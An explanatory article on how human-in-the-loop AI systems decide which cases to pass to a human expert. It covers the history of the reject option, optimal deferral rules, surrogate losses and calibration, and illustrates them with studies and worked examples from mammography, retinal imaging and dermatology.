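# How human-in-the-loop AI systems decide which cases to defer to an expert

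## What is a human in the loop, and what is deferral?

In a human-in-the-loop AI system, a person takes part in the decisions while the system runs. Some of these systems decide most cases on their own and pass the rest to a human expert. How well they work depends a great deal on which cases they pass.

Breast cancer screening gives a simple example. In many programmes, women without symptoms have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, which two radiologists read independently. In the trial *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Spain and colleagues first used a model to sort the mammograms of 31,301 women by risk. Under this procedure, low-risk mammograms counted as normal and no radiologist read them, while two radiologists read each of the others. The researchers also ran the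 ordinary double reading on the same women for comparison, and found that the model-first procedure cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%.

Deferral means that the system passes a case to an expert, who decides it in place of the model, as happened with the other mammograms. The deferral policy is the rule that determines who decides each case. In the Spanish trial, the model kept the low-risk cases and people got the rest. A policy can also take account of how good the expert is at a given type of case, and a system can learn its policy from data.

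### What people mean by the phrase

"Human in the loop" covers much more than this. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote a typical definition that requires only human input "at some level" and judge it too vague to mean anything in practice. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) applies the phrase to every stage of a system's life, from collecting data to live use. A person "in the loop" may label training data, approve each output, watch with the power to intervene, or receive only the cases the system passes on.

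When many machine learning researchers say "human in the loop", they mean labelling, in which a person supplies the right answers for a set of examples and a training algorithm fits the model to them. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), the phrase often refers to this kind of interactive training. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, describe one form of it, active learning, in which the algorithm picks out the examples the model is unsure about and asks a person to label them. Deferral also sends a person the hard cases that the model is unsure about, but it uses the answer to settle the case, and a patient acts on it, whereas active learning adds the answer to the training data, which may improve the model later. Wilson and colleagues accept that interactive training is a loop, since the person's feedback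 returns to the model, but they add that nobody designed it as a form of oversight.

The difference between approving and watching is clearest in military usage. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divides robotic weapons into three groups. With a human in the loop, the weapon can fire only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both without human involvement. If the person does nothing, a weapon with a human on the loop will still fire, but one with a human in the loop will not.

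Time pressure can weaken that distinction, though. The operator of Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system, has to approve a launch almost instantly for the interception to work. The operator of C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, has half a second to override it. Human Rights Watch counts some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision is so limited.

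Outside the military, the terms are used differently again. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, as quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission issues ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, define human-in-the-loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". This is closer to what Human Rights Watch means by "on the loop". Under this definition, a vendor can promise a human in the loop without promising that anyone will intervene. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the person acts during training or during live decisions and, if during live decisions, what effect the person has and who has measured it.

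The person who receives deferred cases fits none of the military categories well. That person alone decides the cases the system defers, but has no role in the cases the model keeps and cannot veto its decisions on them. In military terms, the model-first procedure in Spain had a human in the loop only for the women whose cases the model deferred, and out of the loop for the rest.

### Three ways to divide a decision

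Once a system makes live decisions, it can split the work between model and person in three main ways. These differ in who makes the final decision and how much of the person's time they take.

The model can simply advise a person, who makes the decision. Natarajan and colleagues give the example of a doctor who prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a painful knee injury. The program suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The doctor may change the prescription, or keep it because the pain is acute. Natarajan and colleagues call this "AI-in-the-loop" because the human runs the process, which would continue without the AI. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as by far the most popular arrangement. Advice may speed up a decision, but the person still has to make it. The person also makes every decision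 in *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026), where a trained policy shows supporting information, such as a model's prediction, only in the cases it picks.

In an approval arrangement, the model produces a finished decision and a person signs it off. The person formally has the last word, but in practice the model's proposal becomes the default. A proper review can take as long as deciding afresh, so an organisation that wants to save time has an incentive to cut the review short. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of Robodebt, Australia's automated system for recovering welfare overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees let notices through without a proper review. The EDPS argues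 that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

In deferral, either the model or the expert makes the final decision on each case, and the expert spends no time on the cases the model keeps. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of online content moderation, where a model usually catches the material that obviously breaks the rules and a person, who knows the cultural context, decides on the ambiguous posts.

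Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, worked out a version for mammograms, "decision referral", and simulated it on past exams from the German screening programme. Two thresholds divide the model's assessments into three groups:

- If the model is confident that an exam is normal, it clears the exam.
- If the model is confident that an exam is suspicious, the simulation takes that as the decision too.
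- If the model is not confident either way, the exam goes to the radiologist, who gets no hint of the model's assessment.

The model was less accurate than the average radiologist across all exams, but it did better than the radiologists on exams where its confidence was high. A model that is less accurate overall can therefore still be the right choice to decide a large share of the cases.

An alternative to deferral is to collect an answer from both the human and the model and combine them by some rule. Nalisnick and colleagues count this as a separate way of teaming, and astronomers have used it to identify supernovae from the classifications of volunteers and a neural network. Leibig and colleagues see a major drawback for screening, because the radiologist must still read every exam and the model therefore saves no work.

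Designers have to build deferral into a system. The EDPS lists as a flawed assumption the belief that an automated system will hand control to a human when something unusual happens. A system may register high uncertainty and still continue, particularly if it has no explicit mechanism for passing the case on. In the EDPS's example, a benefits system should be able to recognise a claim in which the income records conflict with the declared income, alert an operator and, where necessary, transfer control.

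Real systems also mix these arrangements. In the Spanish trial, the AI deferred some mammograms to radiologists, then supported the radiologists as they read them.

### Confidence, calibration and the rest of the vocabulary

The model in most of these examples is a classifier, a program that puts each case into one of a fixed set of categories, such as normal and suspicious. Most classifiers also give a probability for each category. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its answer.

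A model's confidence is useful for deferral only if it is related to how often the model is right. Calibration is how closely the two match. If a model labels 1,000 mammograms normal with 99% confidence and is well calibrated, about 990 of them will be normal. If only 950 are, the model is overconfident, and a deferral policy based on its confidence will let it keep cases that should go to an expert.

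Good calibration is not enough, though. Standard double reading in the Spanish trial found cancer in 6.3 women per thousand. If a model gave every mammogram a 0.63% chance of cancer, its calibration over the whole group would be excellent, leaving aside the cancers that the radiologists missed, but it would not help choose which mammograms to show a radiologist. Nalisnick and colleagues class calibration over the whole group as the weakest form. A deferral policy needs the stronger forms, in which the probabilities also hold within smaller and smaller groups of similar cases, because it has to tell one case from another.

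Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides without the expert. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, a radiology news report on the Spanish trial, says that two-thirds of exams did not have to be read by a radiologist, so coverage there was about 67%. Operators can usually adjust coverage by moving a threshold. Raising it saves more of the expert's time, but the model then also decides cases it is less sure about.

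The expert is whoever receives the deferred cases. The term overstates how reliable these people are, since they get tired, disagree with one another and make mistakes, and the model may well be better on some kinds of case.

Experts often have an edge because of side information, which is anything the expert can see or find out about a case that the model cannot. For example, a doctor who has looked after a patient for years knows things that are in no database. If the model and the expert had the same information, a good enough model could in principle match the expert on every case, and the reason for deferring would shrink as models improved. Side information is a reason to defer that better training on the same data does not remove. It also makes it harder to decide when to defer, because the deferral policy has to estimate how much the expert's extra knowledge will help without having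 access to that knowledge.

### Where the idea came from

The question of how to divide work between people and machines is older than machine learning. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people do better, such as improvising and exercising judgement, and what machines do better, such as fast, repetitive work. Engineers came to call this sorting "function allocation", and lists like Fitts's were nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The EDPS uses the nickname for a trap that designers easily fall into, which is to assume that people and machines will work well together once each task is assigned to whichever does it better. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automated system adjusted the stabiliser and pilots were to handle whatever was less routine, but the two did not work well together.

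In 1978, writing about remote-controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced the two columns with a scale of ten levels of automation. It runs from a human who does everything to a computer that acts alone and need not inform the human. At the middle levels, the computer acts once a person approves, or acts unless a person stops it, which is much like the difference between "in" and "on" the loop. The loop itself may also come from this work, since Wilson and colleagues think a diagram by Sheridan and colleagues could be one of the earliest to show one. In the diagram, information flows from sensors to a controller, commands flow back to the machine's moving parts, and a person is connected to the circuit. Wilson and colleagues object that most decision systems have no such return path. A screening result, for example, goes to the patient, not back into the mammogram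 machine.

A Fitts list assigns whole tasks, and a level on the ladder describes how a system handles a task in general. Deferral requires a separate choice for each case, an idea that came from pattern recognition. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published papers in 1957 and 1970 on the reject option, which lets a machine decline to answer when a character is too doubtful. Chow studied how many errors a machine avoids for each extra case it rejects, and later research usually assigned the same penalty to every rejection. These calculations left out who would handle a rejected case and how well that person would do.

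Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, took the expert's performance into account and named the approach learning to defer. Their model can either predict or pass, and they train it on the errors of the whole system, including the expert's. They also proved that the older approach, which applies the same penalty to every rejection, is a special case of theirs that is right if the expert does equally well on every case. Doctors do better on some cases than on others. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the kind that has no pigment. A reject option would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them than the model, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Similarly, if a doctor's decisions are biased against a particular group of patients, a less biased model should probably defer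 less often on that group.

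## Which cases should a machine hand over?

The simplest deferral policy uses only the model's confidence. The model decides the cases where its confidence is high and hands over the rest. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule of this kind for a model that may reject a case instead of answering. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a fixed penalty c. If the model's top answer has probability m of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − m, so the model should reject the case whenever m is below 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers only when its confidence is at least 80%.

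Chow also related the error rate to the rejection rate. If an operator raises the threshold slightly above 80%, the model was about 80% sure of each newly rejected case, so about one in five would have been an error. The operator therefore rejects about five more cases to avoid one more error, or about twenty if the threshold is already at 95%. If the model's probabilities are accurate, an operator can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone by adding up the errors avoided at each step.

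The weak point is the fixed cost, because the chance that a person gets a rejected case wrong differs from case to case.

### Comparing the model with the expert

To put the expert back in, let e be the probability that the expert is right on a given case, and let c now stand only for the cost of the consultation, such as the expert's time. If the model decides, the expected cost is 1 − m. If the expert decides, it is (1 − e) + c. Deferring is at least as cheap when

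m ≤ e − c

The optimal rule is to defer a case when the expert's probability of being right exceeds the machine's by more than the cost of consulting the expert, measured relative to the cost of an error. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved this for free consultations in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) added the consultation cost in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*. They studied a small model that passes cases to a larger, more expensive one, but the mathematics is the same when the second decider is a person.

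An example with invented numbers shows how much the two rules can differ. A skin clinic sees three equally common types of lesion. Its consultation cost is 0.05, so it would accept one extra error to save twenty consultations.

| Type of lesion | Model right | Doctor right | Doctor minus cost | Optimal rule | 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common moles | 95% | 97% | 92% | Model | Model |
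| Lesions without pigment | 60% | 55% | 50% | Model | Doctor |
| Lesions on old scars | 70% | 90% | 85% | Doctor | Doctor |

The optimal rule defers only the lesions on scars. The doctor is also two percentage points better than the model on common moles, but this is less than the five-point penalty for a consultation. The confidence threshold also defers the lesions without pigment, on which the doctor is worse than the model.

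| Policy | Cases the doctor sees | Right decisions | Errors plus consultation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal rule | 33% | 81.7% | 0.200 |
| 80% threshold | 67% | 80.0% | 0.233 |
| Doctor alone | 100% | 80.7% | 0.243 |
| Model alone | 0% | 75.0% | 0.250 |

With the threshold, the doctor does twice as much work as under the optimal rule, and the clinic makes more mistakes than it would under that rule or if the doctor saw every patient.

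No threshold defers only the lesions on scars. As the threshold rises, the machine first defers the lesions without pigment, then also those on scars, and then the moles. Basing the fixed cost on the doctor's average error rate does not help either. The doctor is wrong on 19.3% of cases, and adding 0.05 for the consultation gives a cost of 0.243 per rejection. The resulting threshold of 75.7% defers the same two types of lesion as before.

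The lesions without pigment are a numerical version of the melanoma example from Madras and colleagues. The lesions on scars illustrate the reverse case, where the doctor knows a condition well and the model should pass cases to the doctor more often than its own uncertainty would suggest.

Madras and colleagues prove that the older approach suits an expert who is equally reliable on every case. The older training objective adds a constant penalty, γ, for each rejected case, while theirs adds the expert's loss plus a constant for each deferred case. If the expert's loss is always α, setting that constant to γ − α makes the two objectives identical. So if the doctor in the example were right 80.7% of the time on every type of lesion, the 75.7% threshold would be the optimal rule.

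Jitkrittum and colleagues found a weaker condition that is also sufficient. A confidence threshold does as well as the optimal rule, at every rate of deferral, if the model's confidence ranks the cases in the same order as its advantage over the second decider. In the skin clinic the orders differ, because the model is least confident about lesions without pigment but the doctor's advantage is greatest on scars. Even so, Jitkrittum and colleagues note that confidence thresholds often work remarkably well in practice. The clearest failures come when the second decider is excellent on some cases and poor on others, as human experts often are.

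An organisation that cannot put a price on a consultation can instead limit the share of cases it defers. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, every such limit corresponds to some value of c, so the best policy is still to rank cases by the expert's advantage and defer from the top until the limit is reached. If a ranking mistake leads to the wrong choice between model and expert, the loss equals the gap between the two options, so it is nearly zero when they are evenly matched and large when one is far better.

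### An early test on photographs of the retina

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) applied this comparison to diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which high blood sugar damages the retina, sometimes causing blindness. Doctors grade photographs of the back of the eye on a five-point scale, and a patient at grade three or above needs a specialist. The model had to decide whether to refer each patient. For the test images, the researchers had grades from many individual doctors and a grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion, which they treated as the truth.

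The researchers gave every image a triage score equal to the doctors' expected error minus the algorithm's. A high score means the algorithm is the better choice. They trained two small neural networks to estimate the score for a new image. One predicted when the algorithm would disagree with the doctors' grades, and the other predicted when the doctors would disagree with each other. They then sorted the images by score and assigned a share with the highest scores to the algorithm and the rest to the doctors.

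The second part of the method used the time this saved to have more doctors grade each remaining image, while keeping the total number of doctors' grades fixed. If that total allows one grade per image and the algorithm handles two-thirds of the images, three doctors can grade each of the others, and the majority decides.

Doctors alone made errors on about 5.5% of images, and the algorithm alone on about 4%. Dividing the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Someone who compared only the averages for doctors and the algorithm would have automated every case, leaving the error rate about half a percentage point higher. Performance varied considerably across images. The doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on about 5% of them, while the algorithm made no errors on roughly 40%.

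These error rates are from 2019. The 3.5% reflects both a better choice of decider and more doctors per deferred image, so it does not measure the deferral policy alone. The doctors had graded the images beforehand, and none of them worked with the system. The researchers also tried giving the algorithm different shares of the test images themselves, so the best result is probably slightly better than the system would achieve on new images.

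When Raghu and colleagues sorted the images by the model's own uncertainty alone, dividing the work between the doctors and the algorithm already beat using either one alone. Sorting with the two error-predicting networks did better, and sorting by the true difference in error, which no working system could know, did far better still. The team concluded that predicting who will be wrong might bring more benefit than further small improvements in diagnosis. But on another set of images, with less reliable labels, the extra networks were no better than the model's uncertainty at finding images on which the algorithm made no mistakes, although dividing the work still beat using either doctors or the algorithm alone.

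### Ambiguous, unfamiliar and high-stakes cases

The "difficult" cases that people often say a machine should hand over can involve three different problems, and deferral helps more with some than with others.

A case is ambiguous when the evidence fits more than one answer, as with a blurred photograph of a mole. The model's confidence will rightly be low, but a doctor who looks at the same photograph may do no better. A new photograph would be more useful than a second opinion on the blurred one. Jitkrittum and colleagues analyse an extreme version, in which some cases have random labels. Both deciders are then at chance level on those cases, but a confidence threshold still passes them on, which adds work without improving accuracy.

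An unfamiliar case is unlike the data the model learned from, for example because a clinic has bought a different camera. The problem in such a case is the estimate of m. The model may be 95% confident and wrong, and then no threshold on confidence will catch the error, even though a doctor might have seen the problem at once. Jitkrittum and colleagues include such shifts in the data among the situations where deferring based on confidence fails even if the second decider is excellent. The optimal rule by itself doesn't prevent these errors either, because it assumes that m is accurate.

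If an error in a high-stakes case does L times the usual harm and the consultation cost c stays the same, the model should defer when e − m is at least c/L. On common moles, the doctor's advantage is two points and the consultation cost is five, so deferral is worthwhile once an error does at least two and a half times the usual harm. Higher stakes therefore justify consulting the expert for a smaller advantage, but they never justify consulting an expert who is worse than the model. The lesions without pigment stay with the model for this reason, however serious melanoma is.

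This assumes that all errors on a case are equally bad. Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation lets the loss depend on the kind of error, since a missed melanoma is worse than a needless biopsy. Suppose it is twenty times as bad, and the model gives a lesion a 5% chance of being melanoma. Calling the lesion harmless has an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1, and ordering a biopsy has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The model can therefore account for the stakes by choosing the biopsy, and it should defer only if the expert's answer has a lower expected loss than that.

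Some organisations may also regard a machine's error as worse than the same error by a person, perhaps because it is harder to notice and correct. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the algorithm's errors by a factor, λ. This weighting is separate from high stakes, and can change which cases go to the expert even when high stakes cannot. In the skin clinic, the lesions without pigment go to the doctor if λ is above 1.25, and the clinic accepts more errors in total so that fewer come from a machine.

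Even a large penalty λ on errors need not rule out automation. Raghu and colleagues found that the algorithm made no errors on the 35% of retinal images selected by the model's uncertainty alone, or on the 44% selected with their error predictors. With no errors to penalize, the penalty for automating those images is zero whatever the value of λ. But a finite test without errors does not prove that the risk is zero, and with a large enough λ any remaining risk would matter.

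### What the expert knows and the policy does not

An ideal model would calculate the exact probability of every diagnosis given the image and always choose the most likely one. Nobody who has only the image can be more accurate on average. If 70% of lesions that look a certain way are harmless and the rest are melanomas, answering "harmless" every time is right 70% of the time. A person who sometimes answers "melanoma" is right in only 30% of those cases, which lowers their overall accuracy.

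An expert can beat even this model by knowing something that is not in the image. If the patient mentions that the mole has doubled in size since the spring, the 70% no longer applies. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) give an example from emergency medicine in *To Ask or Not to Ask*. Physicians deciding whether to admit a patient with bleeding in the digestive tract may consider whether the patient is on blood thinners, which the standard nine-variable risk score leaves out. No algorithm trained on those nine variables can make up for the missing information. Real models are not ideal, so experts can also beat them without extra information.

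The deferral policy has no access to the expert's side information, so it has to use the expert's average accuracy across cases that look the same to the system. Suppose the model is right on 80% of lesions that look a certain way. The doctor is right on 99% of them when there is an old photograph for comparison and 55% when there is not. Half the patients have a photograph, but the system has no record of which. The doctor's average is therefore 77%, so the policy keeps all these cases and is right 80% of the time. If the system knew which patients had a photograph, it could defer only those and be right 89.5% of the time, ignoring the cost of consultation.

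Nalisnick and colleagues prove in general that a policy without the side information performs as well as one with it only if, among cases that look alike to the system, that information never changes whether the system or the expert decides better. More training data will not close the gap between the two policies. In the example, though, the clinic could start recording whether an old photograph exists.

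### When no division can win

Complementarity means that a human and a model together do better than either does alone. A deferral policy can achieve this only if the model is better on some cases and the expert on others, and the policy can tell these cases apart often enough.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, worked out these limits for a broader setting, in which a person may also blend the two judgements. They assume that on any type of case the combined result is no better than the better party's and no worse than the worse party's. The combination then cannot outperform both parties overall if one party is at least as good as the other on every type of case, if both have the same error rate on all types, or if the person gives the algorithm the same weight regardless of the case. In deferral, a constant weight amounts to sending cases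 to the expert at random, so the overall performance is an average of the two parties' performance.

In one example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. Patient records come in two equally common types, and the doctor's own judgement gets a quarter of the weight on the first type and three-quarters on the second.

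| | Doctor's error (type 1 / type 2) | Algorithm's error (type 1 / type 2) | Average error together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar strengths | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Different strengths | 1.15 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.45 |

The averages and the weights are the same in both rows, but only the pair with different strengths falls below the algorithm's 0.5. A policy that always picked the better party would bring even the similar pair down to 0.425. So the less the two parties differ, the more accurate the policy has to be to beat the algorithm.

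A human and an algorithm can complement each other even when they find the same cases hard. Donahue and colleagues give another example in which both do worse on the same type of record, as they might on low-resolution images, but together still beat either alone. Complementarity depends on how much the gap between their errors varies from one type of case to another. Donahue and colleagues also show that if human and algorithm achieve complementarity, their combined error cannot be lower than the human's alone on every type of case. In the row with different strengths, the error on records of the second type rises from the doctor's 0.35 to 0.46.

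Whether dividing cases between a person and an algorithm helps can also depend on how well the person performs alone. In a matching experiment, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) compared an algorithm, human participants, and a mixture in which people decided for some patients and the algorithm for the rest. The best participants did better on their own than either the algorithm or the mixture. For the middle group of performers, the mixture did better than either the participants or the algorithm alone, and the best number of patients to hand over was 15.

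Dividing cases between a model and an expert may be worthwhile even if it is no more accurate than the better of the two alone. If a doctor is slightly better than the model on every case, no deferral policy can raise accuracy above the doctor's, but a good one can come close and save most of the doctor's time.

### Should the system combine answers instead?

Deferral lets either the model or the expert decide and ignores the other's information. Pugnana and colleagues object that this is wasteful, and give an example. A case has two yes-or-no features, and each of the four combinations has its own correct label. The model sees one feature and the expert sees the other. Each can narrow the four labels to two but must then guess, so each is right half the time. Every deferral policy is therefore also right half the time, because it only chooses which of them guesses. If the expert instead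 gives the model the missing feature, the combined system is right every time.

The argument is sound, and it does not require the expert to look at every case. Pugnana and colleagues propose a method called learning to ask, in which one model decides alone and a second, "enriched" model also uses the expert's input. The system consults the expert only if the enriched model's expected advantage exceeds a threshold set by the limit on consultations. This is the optimal deferral rule with the combined accuracy of model and expert in place of e. Unlike in ordinary deferral, a model makes the decision even after the expert is consulted, using the expert's input as evidence.

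The benefit of learning to ask is less clear on real cases. Pugnana and colleagues tested it on about 4,400 chest X-rays that had each been checked for four conditions by at least three physicians. They used the physicians' answers to simulate an expert. When this expert said only whether an X-ray was healthy, learning to ask did no better than learning to defer, and both barely beat the expert alone. When the enriched model instead received the share of physicians who had seen each condition, it was up to about 5% more accurate than deferral.

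That advantage was largest when the model decided only 10% of the cases by itself. The method beat both the expert and the model alone only when it consulted the expert on at least 95% of cases. The richer input also pooled the opinions of several physicians, while the deferral method used one simulated verdict. So the experiment shows that richer information helps, but it does not separate the benefit of combining from the benefit of asking more doctors.

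Combining the model's and the expert's judgments can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a model and a doctor look at the same image, each is right 80% of the time, and both say "melanoma". If their errors were independent, and melanoma and harmless lesions were equally common, the chance of melanoma would be about 94%. If both are reacting to the same dark patch, it may still be 80%. Nalisnick and colleagues analysed a standard method that assumes independence. In their experiment with people classifying everyday images, the best-calibrated model never produced the best combination. Better calibration did improve the result when the model saw only an image of the lesion and a simulated expert saw only the lesion's position and the patient's age and sex. They conclude that combining is the more natural choice when the expert has a lot of information the model lacks, which is also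 the situation in which Pugnana and colleagues' example is persuasive.

In practice, a clinician often combines the answers, seeing the AI's advice before making the decision. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, examined seven clinical studies in which clinicians first judged a case alone, then saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. Some of the AI systems were simulated. The final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in only three of the seven studies.

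Campagner and colleagues explain the difference by what happens when the clinician and the AI disagree. If the clinician never changes an answer they both agree on, the final decisions are more accurate than the AI's only if the clinician is right more often than wrong when overriding it. When clinicians in the study of knee scans kept their own answer over the AI's, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Their final accuracy was 77%, below the AI's 80%.

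In all four studies where combining clinicians with AI failed, the AI was the more accurate of the two. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But by their counts, clinicians in each of the four studies wrongly stuck to their own answer far more often than they wrongly gave in to the AI, which suggests a different fault.

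Raghu and colleagues also combined the two approaches. The algorithm decided its share of the retinal images alone, and on the rest its grade was available alongside the doctors' grades. This too beat both full automation and doctors alone. A system can therefore choose which cases to send to an expert, then decide separately whether to use the model's answer as well on those cases.

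## How does a machine learn when to hand over?

The optimal rule compares the model's chance of being right on a case with the expert's, and a training program has to estimate both from past cases. For each one, it needs the case itself, the true answer and the expert's answer. In the chest X-ray example that Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) give in *Who Should Predict?*, the true answer could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, and the expert's answer could come from another radiologist who had no part in it. If the same radiologist supplied both, the expert would always appear to be right, and the system would learn to defer every case.

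The records contain the expert's answers but not the side information the expert used. Most of the methods below use only whether the expert was right, not which wrong answer the expert gave. Madras and colleagues add that the answers need not come from the person who will receive the cases. A developer can pool answers from many people, since people's decisions tend to follow common patterns, but the resulting policy will fit an average expert rather than a particular one.

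### Thresholds and separate estimates

The simplest method, used in Leibig and colleagues' decision referral, sets two thresholds on the score of a trained yes-or-no classifier and defers the cases that fall between them. Madras and colleagues choose the thresholds that minimize the loss of the whole system, including the expert's errors, so a better expert is given a wider range of scores. But the policy still depends only on the classifier's score, so it has the same weakness as any confidence threshold.

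The next method estimates the expert's errors case by case, as Raghu and colleagues did for photographs of the retina. Mozannar and Sontag describe the general procedure. A developer trains a classifier on the true answers, trains a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and defers a case when the second model's probability is higher than the classifier's confidence. Training each model is an ordinary classification problem, so standard tools work. With unlimited data and sufficiently flexible models, the method produces the optimal rule, but it trains the classifier without using any information about the expert.

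### Training the classifier and the policy together

Joint training lets the expert's strengths influence the classifier. In the version by Madras and colleagues, a network produces a prediction and a probability π of deferring, and training minimises the expected loss of the whole system:

(1 − π) × model's loss + π × expert's loss

Training raises π, the probability of deferring a case, if the expert's loss on that case is lower than the model's. The model's loss is multiplied by 1 − π, which gives less weight to cases the system will probably defer, so training fits the classifier mainly to the others. After training, the system defers whenever π exceeds 0.5.

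Mozannar and Sontag tried a version of this method for more than two classes on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, and the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero as it fitted them, while the expert's loss stayed the same, so the expert looked like the worse choice on every training image.

Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "defer" as an extra class. A network for K classes normally produces K scores, and theirs produces one more. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive outputs that add up to 1. Let q(true) be the output for the correct class and q(defer) the output for deferral. The loss on a training case is then:

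- −log q(true), if the expert was wrong
- −log q(true) − log q(defer), if the expert was right

The system gives whichever answer has the largest output, and defers to the expert if that answer is "defer". The aim of training is to reduce the number of errors, but a slight change to the network usually leaves that number unchanged, so the training program can't use it to determine how to adjust the network. The program instead minimizes a surrogate loss, which changes smoothly as the network changes.

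Minimising a stand-in, or surrogate, is only useful if it also reduces the errors. A surrogate is consistent if, as its average value approaches its minimum, the error rate of the resulting decisions approaches the lowest possible. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) defines this formally.

The proof for Mozannar and Sontag's loss considers all cases that look the same to the system. Let p₁ to p_K be the true probabilities of the classes among them, and e the probability that the expert is right. The average loss is

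−p₁ log q₁ − … − p_K log q_K − e log q(defer)

The class probabilities add up to 1, so the weights in this sum add up to 1 + e. The outputs must also add up to 1, and the sum is then smallest when they are proportional to the weights. The ideal output for each class is therefore its probability divided by 1 + e, and the ideal output for deferral is e/(1 + e). Dividing by the same number does not change the order, so "defer" has the largest output exactly when e is greater than the probability of the most likely class. This is the optimal rule for free consultations.

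For example, suppose a lesion is harmless with probability 0.7 and a melanoma with probability 0.3, and the doctor is right about such lesions 90% of the time. The weights add up to 1.9. The ideal outputs are 0.7/1.9 = 0.368 for harmless, 0.3/1.9 = 0.158 for melanoma and 0.9/1.9 = 0.474 for deferral, so the system defers.

### Why these outputs are not probabilities of being right

The decision in this example is correct, but the numbers are misleading. The output for deferral is 0.474, although the doctor is right 90% of the time. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) describes a more extreme case, where two classes are equally likely and the expert is never wrong. The ideal outputs are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. It is hard to tell from these outputs that the classifier can only guess between the classes and the expert is always right.

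In theory, dividing the deferral output by one minus itself gives the expert's accuracy. For example, an output of 0.474 gives 0.474/0.526, or 90%. This assumes that the network reaches the exact minimum of its training loss, where the deferral output never exceeds one half. Real networks miss that minimum, and softmax allows any output below 1, so the deferral output could be 0.6, which would imply that the expert is right 150% of the time.

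Verma and Nalisnick trained a system on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% of the time on the other five. The system's estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 100% on 39.4% of the test images. After they capped those estimates at 100%, the average gap between the estimated and actual accuracy was still 7.58 percentage points. When they used the deferral output itself as the estimate, the gaps were above 30 points.

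A system can make good decisions with badly scaled outputs, because the decision depends only on their order. But an operator needs accurate probabilities to know how risky a deferred case still is, or to set a price for consultations after training.

Verma and Nalisnick's one-vs-all method replaces the single choice among K + 1 options with K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions. For the lesion, these are whether it is harmless, whether it is a melanoma and whether the doctor will be right. A sigmoid function independently turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is the sum of the ordinary losses for each question.

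| | Harmless | Melanoma | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability of being right | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.900 |
| Ideal softmax output | 0.368 | 0.158 | 0.474 |
| Ideal one-vs-all output | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.900 |

This loss is also consistent, and it reduced the average gap in the CIFAR-10 test to 3.01 points. Its accuracy was similar to or better than the softmax method's on tasks that included classifying hate speech, galaxies and skin lesions. The disadvantage is that a trained network's class outputs need not add up to 1, so it might give a lesion 0.8 for harmless and 0.4 for melanoma. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-vs-all classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

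### When the model is too small to learn everything

The main argument for joint training concerns models that cannot fit every pattern in the data. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only draw a straight line between two classes. A straight line separates the classes well in the smaller group but not in the larger one, where even the best possible model would need the expert's side information for some cases. The expert gets every case in the larger group right.

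A classifier trained alone minimizes errors across both groups, and will probably end up with a line that suits neither. It is better to fit only the smaller group and defer the larger one to the expert. This classifier might look poor on its own, because it makes many errors on cases that it will never have to decide.

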